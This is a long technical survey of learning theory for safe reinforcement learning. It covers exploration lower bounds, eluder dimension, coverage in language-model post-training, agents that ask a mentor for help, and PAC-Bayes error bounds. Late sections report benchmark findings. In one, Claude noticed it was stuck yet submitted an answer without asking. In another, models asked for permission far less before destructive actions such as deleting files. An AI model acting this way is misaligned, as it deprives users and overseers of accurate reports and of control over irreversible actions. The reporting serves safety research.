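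*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that even with exact features, a learner can need a number of simulator queries exponential in the number of features d or the episode length L, whichever is smaller. The learner knows that the value of every action under the best policy is exactly a weighted sum of its features, and it can start the simulator in any state. In the worst case, each state offers a huge set of actions with almost perpendicular feature vectors, and the hidden weights equal the feature vector of one of them. The right action's advantage is exponentially small at the last move, where random rewards hide it, and grows step by step towards the start of the episode.

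That construction depends on tiny differences between actions, so Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, required the best action in every state to beat the others by at least a fixed amount. Learning is then efficient with a simulator, but can still take exponentially many episodes without one. In their example, the learner gets information about the secret action only by taking it or by surviving to the last move, and any other action leads to a dead end with probability at least one half. In a 20-move episode, the chance of reaching the last move this way is at most about one in 500,000.

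Which conditions make learning efficient again depends on whether the learner can start wherever it likes:

| Known about the world | With a simulator that starts anywhere | Learning only by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Values approximately linear | exponential | exponential |
| Best action values exactly linear | exponential | exponential |
| The same, with a clear best action | efficient | exponential |
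| The same, with a clear best action and nearly deterministic transitions | efficient | efficient |
| Best action values exactly linear, deterministic transitions | efficient | efficient |
| Transitions and rewards exactly linear | efficient | efficient |

Wang and colleagues also proved that when there is a clear best action, a condition on the spread of the features is enough. Gaussian distributions satisfy this condition. Another option is to assume *completeness*, which means that the function class contains either the values of every policy or the result of working backwards by one move from any function in the class.

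Both exact-feature constructions need exponentially many actions, so they don't settle the question for a cart with four actions. A system that writes whole paragraphs does have that many. The results in the simulator column give limited reassurance about safety, because a simulator that can start anywhere must already model the dangerous states correctly.

### The eluder dimension

These worst cases raise the question of which function classes let a learner draw any conclusions about unvisited states. Russo and Van Roy proposed a measure called the *eluder dimension*, which generalises the fact that a linear model has only a limited number of directions in which the learner can be uncertain. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which no input's value can be reliably predicted from the values at the inputs before it.

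Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, define it as follows. Let f* be the true function and ε the smallest error that matters. The sequence x₁, …, xₘ counts if for every i there is a function fᵢ in the class with

$$|f_i(x_i)-f^{*}(x_i)|>\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{j<i}\bigl(f_i(x_j)-f^{*}(x_j)\bigr)^2\le\varepsilon^2.$$

In other words, some function in the class agrees with the true function f* on all the earlier inputs but not on the next one. The eluder dimension is the largest possible m over all choices of f*. Many regret bounds for function approximation contain this dimension where the tabular bounds contain the number of states and actions.

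For linear functions with ε = 0, the dimension equals d. The difference between two linear functions is also linear, so if it is zero at x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, it is zero at every linear combination of them. It can be nonzero at xᵢ only if xᵢ points in a new direction. With speed and load as features, exact measurements at (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine the cost at every other point, so a third measurement cannot surprise the learner. If small errors are allowed, the learner can be surprised a few more times in the same direction, and the dimension becomes about d·ln(R/ε), where R limits the size of the weights.

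Neural networks behave very differently, even when they have just one unit. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs on a sphere, the unit max(0, v·x − (1 − ε)) produces a bump around a chosen point v, with output ε at v and 0 beyond a short distance. Li and colleagues place many points on the sphere, far enough apart that each lies outside the bumps around all the others. Even if the true function is 0 everywhere, seeing 0 at the earlier points does not rule out a bump at the next one. There are at least (R/4ε)^(d/2) such points. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021) established the result independently.

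With R = 2, ε = 0.1 and 100 features, a linear class has a dimension of about 300, up to a constant, while the single ReLU has a dimension of at least 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴. For the cart, such a bump could be a danger that shows up only in pictures from one angle. A learner that allows for every bump can't rule out a cost of ε at the next picture, however many harmless ones it has seen. If its safety margin is smaller than ε, it has to stay on its baseline.

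A large eluder dimension doesn't prove that a task is hard, because it is only one way to get an upper bound, and Li and colleagues note that such bounds can be too loose. They also show that some nonlinear classes have a small eluder dimension. For parity functions, which depend on whether a chosen set of d binary inputs contains an odd or even number of ones, it is at most d, although representing them as linear functions takes exponentially many features. ReLU functions have a large eluder dimension because they can change in one small region and nowhere else.

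### Two-layer networks that can be learned

Some networks don't have this problem. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Going Beyond Linear RL* that a learner with a simulator can find a nearly optimal policy when a two-layer ReLU network describes the values exactly. The number of samples is polynomial in the numbers of features d and hidden units k if the class is complete or there is a clear best action. Neither condition is necessary if transitions are deterministic, but the general bound in that case is exponential in k.

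The algorithm works backwards from the last move. At each stage it draws feature vectors at random, finds states and actions that have those features, and uses the simulator to measure the reward that follows. It makes a rough estimate of the network's weights from these measurements, then refines the estimate by gradient descent. In the deterministic case it recovers the weights exactly, which leaves no uncertainty about unvisited states.

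The bumps are absent because the hidden units in this class have no added constant. Each unit is therefore active for half of all directions, so random probes soon activate it. The theorem also requires that there are no more hidden units than features, that the weight matrix is not close to degenerate, and that every feature vector within some distance of zero belongs to a real state and action. Camera images don't meet the last condition, because most random pixel settings don't show any place in the warehouse. Without a simulator, Huang and colleagues have efficient methods only when transitions are deterministic and certain polynomials replace the ReLU networks.

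### What deep safe reinforcement learning relies on

Practical methods for deep networks mostly don't measure uncertainty about unvisited states. In *constrained policy optimization*, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, the learner changes its policy in small steps. At each step it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those close to the current one whose estimated cost is within budget. The idea is that a slightly different policy will visit mostly the same states, so data from the current policy remain informative.

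Achiam and colleagues proved that if the current policy meets the budget and each step is solved exactly, the next policy exceeds the budget by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here D is the permitted size of the step, measured as KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. γ is the discount factor, and ε_c is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action would cause in any state. With the ordinary settings D = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,400 times ε_c. If each step costs at most 1, total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous whenever ε_c is above about 0.07. Nobody can compute ε_c from samples either, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the learner has never visited.

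In practice, the learner doesn't solve the steps exactly either. It uses simple approximations of the reward, cost and distance, estimated from recent episodes, and when the policy exceeds the cost limit, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested the method in 2019 on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards. It failed to satisfy the constraint fully in almost all of their environments, while simpler methods that adjust a penalty on cost did better. Deep methods of this kind can reduce violations, but the theorem gives no useful bound on how many remain.

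### Coverage in language-model training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then often use reinforcement learning to make this *base model* produce high-reward responses. If each response has 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses to one prompt, and almost all of them will never be tried. Theorists who work on this setting study the base model's *coverage*, which is how much probability it already gives to good responses, instead of trying to measure uncertainty about each response.

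Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure it by

$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses to }x\mid x)}\right],$$

the average number of attempts that the model π needs to produce a best response to a prompt x. Smaller values are better. If C is 6 for a single prompt, the model gives a best response one time in six, and 26 attempts contain at least one with a probability of over 99%. Choosing the highest-reward response from N attempts is known as Best-of-N sampling.

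Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that training a model to predict text can itself produce good coverage. They define a finer measure, the share of responses from the training distribution whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of at least N. They prove that keeping this share small is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. The share shrinks faster with more data than the usual training loss does, and it needn't grow with the length of the response. These theorems assume that some model in the class matches the training distribution exactly. The share also can't be estimated in general, since nobody knows the true probability of each text.

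Counting is still possible for a task with checkable answers. If 1,000 attempts at a problem produce no correct answer, the chance of a correct answer per attempt is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But this result doesn't distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from zero.

Poor coverage doesn't have to increase the amount of data a learner needs, but it does increase the computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, explain that a learner that deliberately seeks informative responses can learn from on the order of d²/ε² reward measurements, whatever the base model's coverage. They also prove that any algorithm in their framework must sample from the model at least about as many times as the base model would need to produce a good response by chance, up to a limit exponential in the size of the rewards. Their model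 class freezes all but the last layer of a network, which makes it linear in known features before a final conversion to probabilities.

Good coverage at the start can also disappear during training. Suppose a model gives probability 0.1 to its best answer (reward 1), 0.8 to a decent answer (reward 0.9), and 0.1 to a useless answer (reward 0). The average reward is 0.82. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, changes each answer's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over that average. This product is 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 for the best answer and 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 for the decent one. The best answer's score rises by less than the probability-weighted average change of 0.045, so its probability falls even though the expected reward rises.

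Huang, Jiang and colleagues constructed a case where this effect is extreme. The base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer, but training drives that answer's probability down until it is exponentially small in 1/√ε, where ε is the permitted distance from the best reward. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. The reward improves throughout, but somebody watching only the reward would see a plateau after early progress. A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow the desired improvement also allows the collapse.

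The remedy is to penalise distance from the most recent policy and to reset that reference repeatedly. If each round comes close enough to its target, then for most prompts the model keeps producing best answers at least half as often as the base model did. This guarantee holds for any kind of model. The proof that training reaches the targets in a reasonable number of steps covers only models with frozen features, and it requires the reward to be a linear function of those features, which is the earlier linear assumption applied to responses instead of moves.

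Experiments support the importance of coverage, at least when the only feedback is whether the whole answer is right. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that training with this feedback failed to teach models a behaviour to which the base model gave almost no probability. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts. Researchers still disagree about how general these findings are. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work arguing that reinforcement learning extends what a base model can do, as well as work finding that it mostly concentrates probability on responses the model could already give.

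Coverage concerns only the responses that earn the highest reward, which is a more serious limit for safety. If every round in the method of Huang, Jiang and colleagues reaches its target exactly, the probability of a response after t rounds is proportional to its base probability times exp(tηr), where r is its reward and η sets how far each round may move the model. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the same ratio of probabilities as in the base model. If a harmful response earns the highest reward, training makes it more likely by the same factor as a harmless response with the same reward.

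## Can an agent stay safe in an unbounded world by asking for help?

An agent can learn in a world without resets, where some mistakes are permanent, even if it never sees the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues proved this for an agent that can ask a *mentor* for help on any step. The mentor shows the agent the action they would take in the current state. The agent never observes rewards, so these answers are its only feedback.

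Regret here compares the agent with its mentor instead of with the best possible policy. Both start from the same state and run separately for T steps, and regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven therefore accumulates regret until the end of the run. As T grows, the average regret per step must approach zero, and so must the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. An agent could trivially meet the first goal alone by always asking, or the second alone by never asking.

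The mentor can be imperfect, but the theorem only guarantees that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. The agent may repeat the mentor's mistakes, whereas Kosoy's learner could outperform its adviser.

### Advice for nearby states

No mentor can give advice for infinitely many states, so each answer has to be useful in other states too. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, when the agent takes action a in state s. *Local generalization* is the assumption that some constant G satisfies

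$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right|\;\le\;G\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

for all states s and s′, where πᵐ(s) is the mentor's action in s and the right-hand side contains the distance between the two states. Suppose G is 0.5 per metre, and the mentor drove the cart straight ahead at a spot 10 cm from here. Driving straight ahead here is then at most 0.05 riskier than whatever the mentor would do here.

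Plaut and colleagues compare two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. They argue that if the risk did jump at exactly 3 mm, a better description of the two cases would place them far apart. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but the difficulty then lies in finding a suitable measure of distance. At the stairwell, for example, driving forward might be safe 11 cm from the edge and fatal at 9 cm. With distance in metres, G would have to be at least 50, and the regret bound grows in proportion to G.

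### When the mentor's policy is too complicated to learn

A mentor and local generalization are not enough on their own to guarantee safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or, in the worst case, face a probability of catastrophe that approaches 1 as T grows. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows in advance which states it will visit.

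The proof uses a world like a corridor of length 1, divided into a million sections, where every step puts the agent at a random point. In each section, one of two actions is always safe. The other is safe at both ends, but its risk rises to 1 in 2 million in the middle (for G = 1). Because both actions are safe at the boundaries, the always-safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives the agent no information about any other.

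Suppose the agent takes 100 million steps and asks 10,000 times. At least 99% of the sections contain no query, so the agent can only guess in them. About half of its guesses are wrong, with an average risk of 1 in 4 million each. Over roughly 50 million wrong guesses, the risks add up to about 12.4, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−12.4), or about 4 in a million. The construction works whenever the number of sections is much larger than the number of queries and much smaller than the number of steps, which is possible if the share of steps with queries approaches zero.

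The agent fails because the mentor's policy can be any combination of a million separate choices. Safe learning becomes possible if the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's (realizability) and the class is simple enough. When states are partly random, a class is simple enough if it has finite VC dimension, the measure of complexity introduced earlier for error bounds. States are partly random if no set of them is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed baseline distribution.

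If an adversary can choose each state exactly, the policy class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. Suppose the mentor crawls when the cart is within some distance of the stairwell and drives normally otherwise. The class of such rules has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. An adversary can keep placing the cart halfway between the farthest spot where the mentor is known to crawl and the nearest spot where the mentor is known to drive normally, and declare each prediction wrong. The gap between those spots halves each time, so random states seldom land in it.

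Local generalization is still necessary even with a simple policy class. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. In the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even when the policy class has finite VC dimension and the states are partly random.

### From predicting the mentor to staying safe

The algorithm combines a default policy, which predicts the mentor's actions, with a test for unfamiliar states. The proof that it works consists of three *reductions*, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

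It begins with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step. One such learner gives a weight to each candidate policy, chooses its actions according to the weights, and lowers the weight of every policy that predicted the mentor's action wrongly. If the policy class has Littlestone dimension d, some learner makes at most d mistakes in total. With VC dimension d and partly random states, the bound on mistakes is of order d·ln T + 1/σ.

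The first reduction lets the learner see only the answers to randomly timed queries. If the learner asks on 1% of steps, it discovers about one in a hundred of its mistakes. It can make only a few mistakes that it discovers, so it makes at most about a hundred times that many in total.

Any of these mistakes might still be fatal, so the second reduction adds a *nearest-neighbour test*. When the default policy proposes an action, the agent looks for the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took the same action, so a nearby spot where the mentor crawled does not count as support for driving. If that state is farther away than a threshold ρ, the agent asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and records the new state. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. If a proposal passes the test but is wrong, local generalization limits the added risk to Gρ.

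When n numbers describe a state, Plaut and colleagues set ρ to T^(−1/(n+1)). Setting all constants and logarithms to 1 gives the following orders of magnitude:

| Quantity | Order | With n = 1 and T = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly timed queries | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 1,000,000 |
| Queries in unfamiliar states | T^(n/(n+1)) | 10,000 |
| Mistakes by the default policy | T^(1/(2n+2)) | 100 |
| Added risk per mistake | T^(−1/(n+1)) | 0.0001 |
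| Added risk over the whole run | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | 0.01 |

The last row matters most for safety. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over 10,000 steps. But here the total risk shrinks for longer runs, because the risk of each mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. For this to happen, an agent planning a longer run must use a stricter threshold from the start.

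The third reduction shows that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Local generalization now applies to the transition probabilities. If the agent copies an action the mentor took in a state at distance ρ, the probability of reaching any set of next states changes by at most Gρ. This includes every set of traps, so the agent needn't know where the traps are. In the example, these changes add up to about 0.01 over the run, so at any step the agent's chance of being in a trap is at most about one percentage point higher than the mentor's would be. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average loss of reward per step is also at most about 0.01.

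The main theorem combines the three reductions:

$$\text{Regret}=O\!\left(G\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\ln T+\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right),\qquad
\text{Queries}=O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d+\frac{1}{\sigma}+\mathbb{E}[D^{n}]\right)\right),$$

where D is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. With a finite Littlestone dimension, the terms containing σ disappear. Both quantities grow more slowly than T, so the average regret and the share of steps with queries approach zero.

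### How long the agent would have to run

If we again ignore constants and logarithms, the average regret per step falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so getting it below 1% takes 100^(2n+2) = 10^(4n+4) steps. The table assumes one decision per second.

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Steps | Queries | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 3 years |
| 2 | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ | 32,000 years |
| 3 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million years |
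| 10 | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁴² | 3 × 10³⁶ years |

For a camera picture with 10,000 pixels, the number of steps would have about 40,000 digits. These figures also assume that the VC dimension, d, is 1. A policy class of networks with a million weights typically has a VC dimension of at least a million, which raises the figure for n = 1 from 10⁸ to 10³² steps.

For n = 10, the theorem still allows an average loss of 43% after 100 million steps, with queries on 43% of those steps. Like a vacuous error bound, it rules out very little for any feasible run. An operator could choose a stricter threshold, but if the agent's states fill a ten-dimensional region of diameter 1, a threshold of 0.01 could require on the order of 10²⁰ answers. The agent would then be safe because it almost always asks, much as the tabular cart was safe because it repeated its baseline.

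The exponent is large because answers have to cover an n-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite worlds in which every mistake is recoverable. So permanent mistakes don't worsen the known rate when a mentor is available.

The theorem still shows that, under its assumptions, an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient if its mentor's policy is learnable. In the corridor with a million unrelated sections, neither a better algorithm nor more time would make that possible. The bound is an upper limit for the worst world that satisfies the assumptions, so it doesn't show that an ordinary task with ten-dimensional states needs 10⁴⁴ steps. If the states an agent meets lie close to a two-dimensional surface, for example, far fewer answers from the mentor might cover them.

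Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It must build a *cover*, a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and update a weight for every policy on the list. For VC dimension 10 and T = 10⁸, their earlier paper's limit on the size of this list is about 10⁹⁶ policies. The agent must also observe the full state and measure distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare the distance requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

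To remedy the slow rate, they suggest giving the agent data before it starts, so that the mentor's answers don't have to cover the whole space. This could greatly reduce the number of queries in ordinary situations. But the data would be most likely to lack rare dangerous states, and in those states the agent would still have to recognise that it should ask.

### Asking too late in CoinRun

Distance is hard to measure for images. Two camera pictures that differ only in one small object are almost identical pixel by pixel, but they may require different actions. Comparing a trained network's internal representations of the pictures might provide a better measure. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested several ways of using such a network to decide when to ask for help.

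The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it was in a random place, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the mentor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. The researchers ran the agent on 1,000 levels and compared how often it reached the coin with each method at a given rate of asking.

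Five methods relied on the agent's uncertainty about its next action. One had the agent ask for help whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Two others used Deep SVDD, a network that learns to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and treats inputs that land far from the sphere's centre as anomalies. One version received the raw image and the other received the agent's internal representation.

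All seven methods did better than never asking for help. But asking at random times beat all five uncertainty methods and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Agents using the uncertainty methods asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. In training, the level had always ended there with a reward, and now it didn't. Random requests came throughout the level, so some came before the agent had passed the coin.

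To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. These controllers aren't practical, because they need advance access to the test conditions, but their behaviour helps explain the late requests.

| Controller's input | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
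| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

Both controllers did much better than the other methods, and even better than the mentor playing alone. The controller given the raw image asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level, while the one given only the internal representation asked near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the representation doesn't capture the coin at all. Running right had always been enough to earn the reward in training, so encoding the coin's position was unnecessary.

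This would be a serious problem for the theorem. If the representation leaves out the coin, two states that need different actions can be at distance zero, and then local generalization doesn't hold for any value of G. The nearest-neighbour test would then let the agent act when it should ask for help. However, the experiment didn't test Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, and the agent didn't learn from the mentor's answers.

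### Newer experiments

The problem also appears outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. In 15 environments, controllers trained under test conditions did better with raw observations than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. In ten, such controllers did substantially better than the best practical method, which suggests that simple thresholds on uncertainty or novelty are too crude.

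Language models can ask for help in words, but they also have trouble recognising when they should. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The model could recover them by asking a simulated human, but most of the gaps became apparent only after it had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

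Noticing a gap didn't always lead to a question. In 45% of the cases that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, by rewarding questions about real gaps and penalising irrelevant ones. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks. But the researchers could give this reward only because they had created the gaps themselves and knew which questions were relevant, which isn't possible for a danger that nobody has identified.

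*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how often ten newer models ask before acting. Each model first saw a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and chose whether to go ahead, ask or refuse. It then got the same situation as a task to carry out with simulated tools. All ten models asked less often when they had to carry out the task. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the instructions mentioned permission.

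When a written rule determined whether to ask for help, the three models Pochampally tested followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. Such rules can protect against dangers that their writers foresaw. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee also requires the agent to ask in states that no one foresaw, so the agent needs a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a state is.

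## How did error bounds for deep networks become informative?

Predicting labels is easier than acting safely because the examples come from a fixed source, the learner's guesses don't change what it sees next, and a wrong guess during training harms nobody. Even so, it was 2017 before Dziugaite and Roy computed what they believed was the first informative error bound for a modern deep network with more weights than training examples.

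### Counting the weights

The classical approach uses the number of parameters to bound the *generalization gap*, the difference between a model's average loss on new data and on its training data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) gives the standard bound, which is of order √(p/m) for p weights and m training examples. Once p reaches m, this is no better than the trivial bound of 1. This is why 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the bound uninformative on MNIST. Each image has 784 pixels, so these units have 56,448 connections to the input, more than the 55,000 training images.

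For decades the standard advice was to use fewer weights than examples, penalise large weights, or stop training before the fit became perfect. Deep networks often did well when their designers ignored all three, and larger networks often did better than smaller ones.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how badly this fits the classical theory. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and then trained the same networks again after replacing every label with a random one. One network with 1.65 million weights, trained without any explicit penalty or other regularization, gave these results:

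| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised the random labels completely, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with 2m + d weights can fit any labels for m inputs of d numbers each. For MNIST, that is about 111,000 weights.

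The two runs in the table differed only in their labels, but their gaps were 14 and 90 percentage points. The VC dimension is the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. Neither can *uniform stability*, which measures how much a training method's output can change when one example changes, whatever the labels are. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the networks were effectively a simple class, their gap would be small, and the unavoidable errors on new random labels would appear in training too, but they did not.

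Regularization did not explain the difference either. Penalties and altered copies of the images raised test accuracy on the true labels from 86% to 89%, a useful gain but a small one next to the gap of 90 points. An informative bound would have to depend on something that differs between a network trained on real labels and one trained on noise.

### Measuring the weights

The size of the weights was an obvious candidate. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, there are bounds on the gap of order √(‖w‖²/m), which don't depend on the number of weights. A network that has to memorise noise tends to need larger weights, so such a bound can at least differ between the two runs.

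However, norm-based bounds typically multiply together the norms of all of a deep network's layers. If each of ten layers can stretch its input by a factor of 2, the product is 1,024. In *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019) cite a finding by Arora and colleagues that these bounds were larger than a plain parameter count for some networks in practical use.

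Dziugaite and Roy tried one of the better versions on MNIST. It uses the *path norm*, which is found by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each route from an input pixel to the output, then adding up the products. For a two-layer network and 55,000 images, the bound is vacuous once the path norm exceeds about 11 times the margin by which the network gets its training examples right. With ordinary random starting weights, a network with 600 hidden units has a path norm of about 390. They made the starting weights 400 times smaller to tighten the bound, but it still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. Penalizing the path norm could keep the bound below 1, but only with a penalty so strong that the training error stayed at 20% or more.

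More training data can make an error bound worse. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on different numbers of MNIST images, m, updating the weights after every image. The test error fell as m^(−0.43), while two well-known norm-based bounds rose as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of 4.8. The bounds rose because the weights moved further from their starting point as m grew, which outweighed the division by √m. The bounds scaled better with larger batches, so the increase isn't universal, but a bound that can rise as test error falls is a poor explanation of why the network works.

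### The idea of PAC-Bayes

*PAC-Bayes* bounds start from a union bound that divides δ unequally among the rules. Rule h gets the share δP(h), where P is a probability distribution over rules, called the *prior*, that is fixed before seeing the data. The term ln|H| in the basic bound then becomes ln(1/P(h)), which is small for any rule with high prior probability, even if the class is enormous.

A network usually works just as well if its weights change a little, and PAC-Bayes takes advantage of this too. Instead of one network, consider a distribution Q over similar networks (the *posterior*), which may depend on the data. The cost is now the KL divergence

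$$\text{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right].$$

Suppose P is uniform over a million rules. Singling out one of them takes ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If any of a thousand rules would do, Q can be uniform over those thousand, which takes only ln(1,000,000/1,000) = 6.9 nats.

To turn this into a bound, we need a measure of the difference between an observed error rate q and a true error rate p:

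$$\text{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The proof uses a general inequality. For any function f of the network, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Let f be m times the kl difference between a network's training error and its true error. For any one network fixed in advance, e^f is at most 2√m on average over random training sets. Since P doesn't depend on the data, the same limit holds for the average over P, so that average exceeds 2√m/δ with probability at most δ. Because kl is convex, the difference between two average error rates is no larger than the average difference. Putting these steps together, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

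$$\text{kl}\bigl(\text{training error of }Q\,\big\|\,\text{true error of }Q\bigr)\le\frac{\text{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{m}.$$

The inequality holds for every Q at once, so a program may search for the best Q after seeing the data.

With a training error of 3%, 55,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is (5,000 + 9.1)/55,000 = 0.091. The largest true error p for which kl(0.03‖p) is at most 0.091 is about 16%. A simpler square-root version, 0.03 + √(0.091/2), gives 24%. It is looser because it leaves out the fact that error rates near zero vary less from sample to sample.

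The number of weights affects this calculation only through the divergence. Suppose the prior P and the distribution Q are both normal. A weight adds nothing to the divergence if it has the same centre and width under Q as under P, and about 1.8 nats if Q keeps the centre but narrows the width to a tenth. A divergence of 5,000 nats therefore allows about 2,800 weights narrowed this much, however many unchanged weights the network also has.

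### The first informative numbers

Langford and Caruana had used this approach in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. They tested how far each weight could move without hurting accuracy. In a large network, most single weights have almost no effect, so that test reveals little. Dziugaite and Roy instead minimised the bound itself.

They simplified MNIST to two classes, the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9, and trained networks in the ordinary way. Starting from the trained weights, they ran another 200,000 steps of gradient descent to choose a mean and a variance for every weight, balancing training error against divergence from the prior. The prior was a normal distribution centred on the random initial weights. This is legitimate because those weights don't depend on the data, and it gave much better bounds than a prior centred on zero. They could also choose the prior's width from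 a list fixed in advance, using a union bound that made the result slightly looser.

| Network | Weights | Divergence (nats) | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| Three hidden layers of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous |

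For the networks trained on true labels, the error bounds were all between 16% and 22%, with 96.5% confidence, compared with the 50% error expected from guessing. The largest network has seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only about five percentage points higher. The bound for the network trained on random labels is vacuous, as it should be, since that network did no better than chance on new images.

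The bounds were still far above the real error rates. A bound computed from images kept out of training was about 3%, so PAC-Bayes was a much worse way to estimate how often the network errs than testing it. But PAC-Bayes allowed every image to be used for training, and the result suggested that the error was low because the trained network lay in a large region of networks that were almost as good.

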